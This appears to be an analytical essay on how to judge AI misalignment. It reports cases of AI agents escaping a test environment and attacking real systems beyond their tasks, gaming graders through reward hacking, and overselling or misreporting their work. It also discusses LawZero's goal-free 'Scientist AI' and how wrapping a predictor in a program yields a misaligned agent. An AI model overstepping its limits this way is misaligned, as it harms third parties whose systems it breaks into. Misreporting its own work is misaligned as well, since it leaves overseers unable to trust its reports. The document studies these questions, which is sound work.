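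These cases are hard to judge partly because the same behavior can come from a plan or a reflex. A dog that whines at the door may be trying to make its owner believe it needs to go out, or it may only have learned that whining leads to playtime in the garden. Models also readily play roles, and a model told to deceive in a story may not intend to mislead anyone. Claude's task was to play an attacker in a game, and Mythos 5 thought the automated scanners that installed its software were scripted actors.

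Their point about context, that a prompt can apparently change what a model believes and not just what it says, applies most directly to the fresh copies. A model that contradicts itself across conversations may therefore be honest in each. The copies showed that Mythos 5 could recognize a real system when given one result by itself, but not that the model in the incident knew it was attacking one.

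To investigate the question, Smith and colleagues recommend putting a model into closely related situations and checking how its actions change. Anthropic did this by editing the records. The edits ruled out the possibility that Mythos 5 would hold back at the first serious sign that the situation was real, and the possibility that Opus 4.7 attacked only because it thought its target was fictional, but they left several others open.

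*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and co-authors, warns against reading intentions into AI behavior. It compares research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. It argues that the ape researchers relied too much on striking anecdotes, credited the animals with human traits too readily, and lacked a clear theory of what would count as success. A published excerpt in which Claude talks itself into continuing is also a striking anecdote. Anthropic's comparisons between edited and unedited records partly answer this criticism because they include a control condition. But calling the models "reckless" implies that they knew they were taking a risk, which no experiment established.

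### The Hugging Face dispute

Also in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the isolated environment where the company was testing their cybersecurity skills and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, said the model had been doing what it was asked. Mogull (2026), in *The Model Did Exactly What We Asked*, likewise wrote that the AI had not turned on anyone and was trying to achieve its defined objective.

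OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". OpenAI's view had changed much as Anthropic's had. The company first saw the break-in mainly as a security issue, and later as the result of models turning to misaligned strategies on hard tasks, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*.

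Stamos and OpenAI may largely agree about what the models were after, though they sound as if they disagree. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls the case a perfect example of an AI pursuing goals based on task success in unintended ways, and Mogull could accept nearly all of that description. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* also describes an agent that pursued its objective far beyond what the researchers intended. The two sides differ over what counts as the target. The agents were working towards the result that the test asked for, but they were working against the target if it also includes the limits that any tester would take for granted.

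Some details count against Stamos even on his own terms. Most of the agents already had the answer to their task, but carried on because they wrongly thought the grading program would also check how they had found it. They were pursuing a good grade, which was not quite what they had been asked to do. Others strayed from their own tasks and did things that might help the other agents.

A false belief is also a much weaker excuse here than it was for Claude. One OpenAI agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and possibly outside its task, then weighed this against reaching the solution. Some agents refused to take part because they considered it unethical. As with Claude, the agents' written reasoning may not reflect what drove their actions, but anyone defending them as honestly mistaken would have to account for these statements.

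OpenAI said a primary cause of the incident was reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its developers did not intend. Anthropic found some support for that explanation in a simplified simulation of the incident. None of its released Claude models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to be more prone to reward hacking carried it out in 38 percent of runs.

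### Verdicts based on what people wanted

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the evaluation group METR, uses the user's intention as its standard and lists 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against it. METR scores each incident for overreach (how far the agent went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to hide this). Twenty-five involved both. The list doesn't show how common such behavior is, because METR included only the most interesting cases from its own tests and took most of the rest from public reports. It had found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating in those tests.

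METR's definition describes the agents as acting "deliberately" and scores how far each one "knowingly" went, although it appears purely behavioral. If we take those words seriously, it's unclear whether Opus 4.7's attack belongs on the list. The model did something its operator did not want, but it usually answered that it had permission. METR's severity grades avoid this difficulty because they depend on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent, which an engineer can estimate without knowing what the agent knew.

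In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued more broadly that current AI systems are misaligned in a "mundane behavioral sense". He said they oversell their work, play down problems, and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't. He had mostly seen this in Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, on long or difficult tasks whose results are hard to check. He would call a human colleague who behaved this way pathologically dishonest, but he added that traits found together in people need not occur together in AI systems.

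Greenblatt's claim is about behavior, so it is fairly easy to test. He gave about a 70 percent chance that within a year the problem would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to using the systems. He was much less sure what caused it. When he asked a model whether it had followed all of its instructions, it typically answered at once that it had not, which suggested to him that it might have known "at some level". But the question may have prompted the model to check for the first time, just as the fresh copies of Mythos 5 noticed things that the original had overlooked.

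### Leaving out the goals

In the blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar objects to accounts of the incident that describe the agents as if they were people, and says he would prefer something closer to a report on a plane crash. The table shows what would happen to the verdicts if everyone wrote that way.

| Verdict | What a crash report could keep | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
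| Operational failure | The instructions described a simulation, but the machines were connected to the internet | The models were honestly mistaken |
| Biased reasoning | Mythos 5 read the same evidence differently by itself and in the middle of the task | It favored the reading that let it continue |
| Recklessness | Signs that the systems were real did not reduce the attacks | It cared too little about harm |
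| METR's overreach | The agent went beyond what the user intended | It knew that it was doing so |
| Greenblatt's claim | The models' reports make their work look better than it is | Almost nothing |

Many of the repairs require only the middle column. Anthropic can close the connection, state which systems are off limits and give models a way to abandon a broken task. It can also change the training. The training for the final version of Mythos 5 omitted some tasks that reward a model for accepting failure, partly because Anthropic suspected they made the model lazy. Another version, trained with more tasks that teach appropriate limits, scored an average of about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

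A crash report might explain the bias without mentioning any wish to continue. Many of Claude's training environments are simulations, and Anthropic suspects that this inclines its models to conclude that they are in one whenever they are uncertain. That would be a bad habit, like GPT-4o's possible habit of agreeing with its users.

The model's behavior is harder to explain without the goal of completing the task. When Anthropic showed the research model only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, the model never attacked the real systems, but it always began looking for another simulated target. We could have predicted that search by assuming the model was trying to find the flag, but not from a list of its past actions. The model also meets a condition close to the one Kenton and colleagues set for agents, since it changed its behavior when it had reason to think that its actions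 would have different effects. Fenoglio's objection that people supplied the objective makes no difference here.

The "neither" verdict therefore fits these agents poorly. Their goal of finding the flag is about as well supported as any goal ascribed to a language model, so we can ask whether they pursued it as their operators wanted. The answer for each model remains in doubt and depends on its beliefs and how much weight it gave to harm.

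Even the goal doesn't explain all of the behavior. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90 percent of reruns when the last thing it had read was a reminder that only the systems named in its task were permitted. It stopped in only 40 percent when the reminder came three turns earlier. An agent that had either accepted or rejected the limit should have behaved the same way in both cases. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model continues whatever it has recently been doing. If so, a single warning at the start of a thirty-hour task would be unreliable.

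## Scientist AI, a system designed to have no goals

The AI agents that attacked real systems in 2026 had at least one goal, to finish their tasks. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, discussed such incidents that September in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* He had by then argued for more than a year for building AI without goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions with probabilities, but would not try to bring anything about. In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to develop it.

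If the design works, Scientist AI will be neither aligned nor misaligned under a motivational definition. The same is true of a household thermostat, but few people worry about thermostats. Because LawZero wants Scientist AI to be highly intelligent, Scientist AI is a better test of whether the "neither" verdict should reassure anyone.

### How it would answer a question

The 2025 design combines a world model, which proposes theories that could explain the data, with an inference machine, which averages the theories' predictions. The average gives more weight to theories that are simple and fit the data well. As in Orseau and colleagues' method, each extra bit needed to describe a theory halves its starting weight.

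Suppose a hospital asks whether a software patch will crash its computers, and two theories explain the patch's test results equally well. One is two bits shorter, so it gets four times the weight of the other, or 0.8 against 0.2. The shorter theory implies a 1 percent chance of a crash and the longer one a 60 percent chance. The answer is

0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.128.

A system that relied only on the likelier theory would report 1 percent. Scientist AI would report about 13 percent, so a hospital that accepts risks of up to 5 percent would hold the patch back. Its probabilities should also be calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 13 percent probability happen about 13 percent of the time.

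The training data need special treatment because people write to persuade, entertain or deceive, and a model that imitates their writing may pick up their drives. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that this could explain why some models have broken safety rules to protect other AI systems, even though doing so did not help with their assigned tasks. Scientist AI would learn from text that names the source of each claim. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". An ordinary model would tend to repeat the sentence, whereas Scientist AI would learn more about the people who say it and separately estimate whether they are right. LawZero has specified what this relabeling must achieve but has not yet published a complete method.

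### Keeping goals out

Bengio and colleagues think an AI system needs three things to be a dangerous agent: intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and goal-directedness. They want to keep the intelligence, restrict the ability to act and eliminate the goal-directedness. A system is goal-directed, in their sense, if it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. A program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs as accurately as it can has no such preference, but it would have one if it artificially gave "dog" double weight.

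Even a system that only makes forecasts could acquire a preference if its developers trained it on the results. Suppose a forecast can cause a bank run. If the system publishes a 10 percent chance that a bank will fail, depositors stay calm and the chance really is 10 percent. If it publishes 98 percent, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance really is 98 percent. Both forecasts are calibrated, but if the developers score them afterwards by squared error, the average penalties are

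10 percent: 0.10 × 0.90² + 0.90 × 0.10² = 0.09

98 percent: 0.98 × 0.02² + 0.02 × 0.98² ≈ 0.02.

Training on these scores would favor the forecast that ruins the bank, because the outcome is easier to predict when the bank is almost certain to fail. LawZero therefore requires "consequence invariance", a rule that training must never reward or select a version of the system for what its published answers cause. During training, developers would ask how likely the bank would be to fail *if* the published forecast were 10 percent, or 98 percent. Separate, human-readable code would then choose between the forecasts that would come true, for instance by taking the less harmful one. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to such "if" questions is an open problem.

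The difference between a predictor and an agent is more than a matter of labels, even though a program that grades chess moves and a program that plays chess may do the same calculation, with the result called a grade in one case and a move in the other. Suppose a player announces that she will always make the move with the *lowest* grade. An agent with the goal of making her win would reverse its grades, while a predictor would keep giving good moves high grades. Kenton and colleagues' condition for agents also separates the two this way, since only the agent adapts to a change in what its outputs do.

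### What LawZero has shown so far

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a mathematical argument that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. They group all the predictors that training might produce by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and let *C* be the most that training could multiply that share. Then

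probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

If *R* were one in a trillion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion. Nobody can calculate either number in practice. The paper argues that *R* is small because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes, and that *C* is small because nothing in training rewards harmful consequences. Researchers could refute the first claim by finding many dangerous predictors in one group, but finding none would not prove it.

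The paper gives the example of a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. To cause severe harm, it might have to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users. If 1 percent of predictors make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper offers this figure only to give a sense of scale, and its theorem does not assume independence. But the figure is so small almost entirely because the example does assume it. If 1 percent of predictors fail to recognize that constant flattery can feed a delusion, that one failure could produce all 10,000 mistakes, which would make the share 1 in 100. Training should penalize such a broad error, because the design requires practice on questions about safety, but this helps only if the data reveal the hazard.

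A predictor with this blind spot could count as dangerous without having a goal. Bengio and colleagues define a dangerous predictor by how much its answers would raise the risk of a chosen harm, so their case for a system without goals still depends on a question about harm. Their argument excludes the risks from deliberate misuse, mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and agents that people build around the predictor.

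LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) repeats these limits and says the argument is a formal case that rests on assumptions, not a guarantee. The evidence that Scientist AI would have no goals is still mostly theoretical, because LawZero has not finished building it. In July 2026 LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and test the system's main components. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and that the system would first be used to block harmful actions by other AI systems.

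### Is "neither" a dodge?

A critic could say that calling a system "neither aligned nor misaligned" avoids the question of whether it causes harm. A social media feed can make its users more hostile without having that as a goal, and Scientist AI could do more harm than that by answering a question correctly. An honest, calibrated predictor would be more useful to someone trying to make a biological weapon than a chatbot that makes things up. Bengio and colleagues listed this danger in 2025, along with propaganda tailored to influence elections. Fornasiere and colleagues would restrict access, refuse questions about what people would do, and have a second copy of the system screen for harm. These precautions would be necessary even if the system had no goals.

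The critic can also point out that the verdict gives developers an excuse to skip tests. A release checklist might have a section called "Misalignment" with tests for sabotage, false answers and dangerous advice. If someone writes "not applicable, the model has no goals" at the top, the developer skips all three. The lack of goals may be a good reason to drop the sabotage test, but it is irrelevant to the other two. This could happen without any dishonesty. Kaltenpoth and Müller count false answers as an alignment problem and Christiano does not, so a company could easily take its list of tests from one definition and its reason for skipping them from the other.

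The most serious objection is that a model without goals can become part of an agent as soon as a program acts on its answers. For example, a landlord who wants every tenant out of a building by June could write a short program that acts on the model's predictions.

1. The program lists some things the landlord could do.
2. For each one, it asks the predictor how likely the building is to be empty by June if the landlord does it.
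3. It picks the action with the highest probability.
4. It carries out the action by sending emails and placing orders.
5. It adds what happened to a log, includes the log in the next set of questions, and returns to the first step.

In the table, a court bans the night repairs after the program has started them.

| Action | Chance of an empty building at first | Chance after the court order |
|---|---|---|
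| Offer each tenant money to leave | 35 percent | 35 percent |
| Start noisy repairs at night | **60 percent** | 5 percent |
| Turn off the heating "for maintenance" | 55 percent | **50 percent** |

The program starts the repairs, and when the court stops them it turns off the heating, although nobody wrote an instruction about courts. Like the improved thermostat, the combination of program and predictor finds another way to reach its goal when someone blocks the first. Because that goal conflicts with what the tenants want, the combination is a misaligned agent from their point of view. The predictor inside it is neither aligned nor misaligned, and it would give the same probabilities to a tenants' union that wanted to know what to guard against.

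Bengio and colleagues described this kind of loop in 2025 and warned that someone might create one by accident. One of their safeguards is that the predictor keeps no memory between questions, but the landlord's log supplies that memory from outside. Another is a second copy of Scientist AI that blocks risky steps. The landlord could leave it out if he had his own copy of the model. Even with it in place, small risks may add up. Suppose it lets through any step that raises the natural log of the odds of serious harm by less than 0.1. A hundred steps that each raise it by 0.05 would all pass. If the increases add up, the odds grow by a factor of *e*⁵, about 148, which turns a risk of 1 in 1,000 into about 13 percent. The 2026 safety case acknowledges this problem and suggests a risk budget for the whole deployment, but leaves the details to future work.

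Building an agent this way does have one advantage over training one. The landlord's goal is written in the program, where a judge could read it, whereas Anthropic had to rerun its models many times to work out why they had acted as they did. LawZero is relying on this advantage, since it says its current research includes agents based on the predictor.

### Do tools turn into agents?

A landlord who approved every step himself would be slower than one who let the program run. The essayist Gwern Branwen gave a similar reason in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) for expecting people to turn tools into agents. By a tool he meant a system that only supplies information and leaves a human to decide and act. He argued that agents will be better than tools at getting things done, which will give companies that use them an advantage. He also argued that agents will be better at learning,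 because a system learns more from the same resources if it can take actions such as choosing which data to collect, which calculations to run and when to stop.

Scientist AI illustrates Gwern's second point. Fornasiere and colleagues explain that if two theories fit all past observations equally well, the system will average over both and have no incentive to find out which is right. An agent could run an experiment to find out. As a partial answer, Bengio and his co-authors propose training another program to suggest the experiments that would reduce uncertainty most, and letting people carry them out. But a laboratory that let the program run its own experiments might get results sooner, so the competitive pressure Gwern described would remain.

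*Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), by Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford, in effect replies to Gwern's argument. Drexler expected very capable AI to consist of many services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. To design a bridge, for example, one service could draft plans, another could look for weaknesses and a third could estimate costs, while people chose between the results. Some services might plan and act within their tasks, so Drexler can accept much of what Gwern says about the value of acting. But he denies that competition therefore leads to a single agent with open-ended goals, since someone who wants a bridge gains nothing from a designer with its own long-term plans.

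Gwern was right about the general direction, since companies have turned text-predicting models into agents that work for days. Drexler's reply still matters because many of these agents have tasks with a definite end. But the Claude models that attacked real companies also had such tasks and still exceeded their limits. Drexler's services would be reassuring only if somebody also limited what each one could access and checked that the limits worked.

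### What the verdict is good for

The landlord's program also shows why it can be useful to call a model neither aligned nor misaligned. If a newspaper reported that "a misaligned AI" had turned off the tenants' heating, readers might look for a fault in the predictor, which had worked perfectly. The verdict "neither" directs attention to the landlord, who chose the goal, started the program and could have stopped it, and to whoever sold him the predictor without asking how he would use it.

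The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a broader argument of this sort in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). Whether a model's output does harm often depends on information the model doesn't have. A model can write a persuasive email without any information about whether the sender is advertising shoes or stealing passwords, because the harmful part is a link or attachment that someone adds later. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defenses against misuse to be outside the model, for example in filters on incoming email. *AI Safety* reaches the compatible conclusion that Scientist AI is one component of a safe system that still needs "independent verification and operational controls".

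This argument supports the critic as well as the defender, because if safety is not a property of a model, having no goals cannot make a model safe. The argument is also less convincing for agents that respond to defenses. A filter that blocks a dangerous link will stop a program that only writes emails, but an agent trying to get a password might telephone the victim instead. So people who set up defenses outside a model still need to know whether they are dealing with an agent.

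A verdict of "neither" can also keep people from trying remedies that only make sense for something like a mind. Letting Anthropic's research model abandon a broken task made sense because it was an agent that kept looking for ways to finish, but offering Scientist AI a way out of a difficult question would achieve nothing. If Scientist AI underestimated the danger of the hospital's patch because its data included no similar failures, engineers would need better data or a stricter limit, and questioning it about its motives would waste their time. But they would first need good evidence that it had no motives, and Bengio and colleagues concede that they cannot completely rule out a hidden goal-seeking process inside the network.

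### Two questions before a release

Suppose that a hospital is deciding whether to use a predictor that estimates each patient's risk of suddenly getting worse overnight. Two questions need separate answers:

- Is it an agent with the wrong goals?
- What harm can it do in this use?

Suppose the developer has shown that the predictor has no goals, so the answer to the question about goals is "not applicable". The hospital's past records include 100 patients who got worse. Nurses caught 90 of them in time on their ordinary rounds, and the predictor would have flagged 80. Suppose also that a doctor visits every flagged patient and always finds the problem.

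If the hospital used the predictor in addition to the rounds, it would miss only the patients that both missed. That would be at most 10 patients, and about 2 if the nurses and the predictor miss patients independently (0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02). The hospital could instead save money by cancelling the rounds and checking only the patients the predictor flags.

| | Rounds only | Rounds and predictor | Predictor only |
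|---|---|---|---|
| An agent with the wrong goals? | No predictor in use | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Patients missed out of 100 | 10 | 10 at most, perhaps 2 | 20 |
| Decision | Current practice | Approve a trial | Reject |

The hospital should approve one use and reject the other, although the predictor is the same and has no goals in either. The verdict "not applicable" would be the same whether the predictor missed 2 patients or 20, so it doesn't settle the question about harm.

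The two questions also require different evidence. To show that the predictor has no goals, the developer could produce training records showing that no reward depended on what happened after an answer. It could also tell the predictor that the hospital will ignore its warnings, or do the opposite of what they suggest, and check that its estimates change only as much as the patients' real chances would. Even complete training records wouldn't show how much harm the predictor could do. To find that out, the hospital has to count missed patients on its own wards, watch whether nurses relax when they see a low score, and see what happens when the system goes down.

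The hospital would have to ask about goals again if it changed what it connected to the predictor. For example, it might add a program that chooses whatever action most reduces the predicted number of emergencies on a ward. That program might transfer the sickest patients to another ward, where they would be just as ill but would no longer be included in the number. The combined system would have a goal that differs from what the hospital wanted, even though the predictor itself would still have none.

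Knowing that the predictor has no goals makes a trial easier to interpret. An agent might do well in a trial in order to be released, then behave differently afterward. A predictor without goals would have no such reason to change. But it could still do worse in January than in a June trial because more patients have flu, so the hospital would have to keep checking its predictions.
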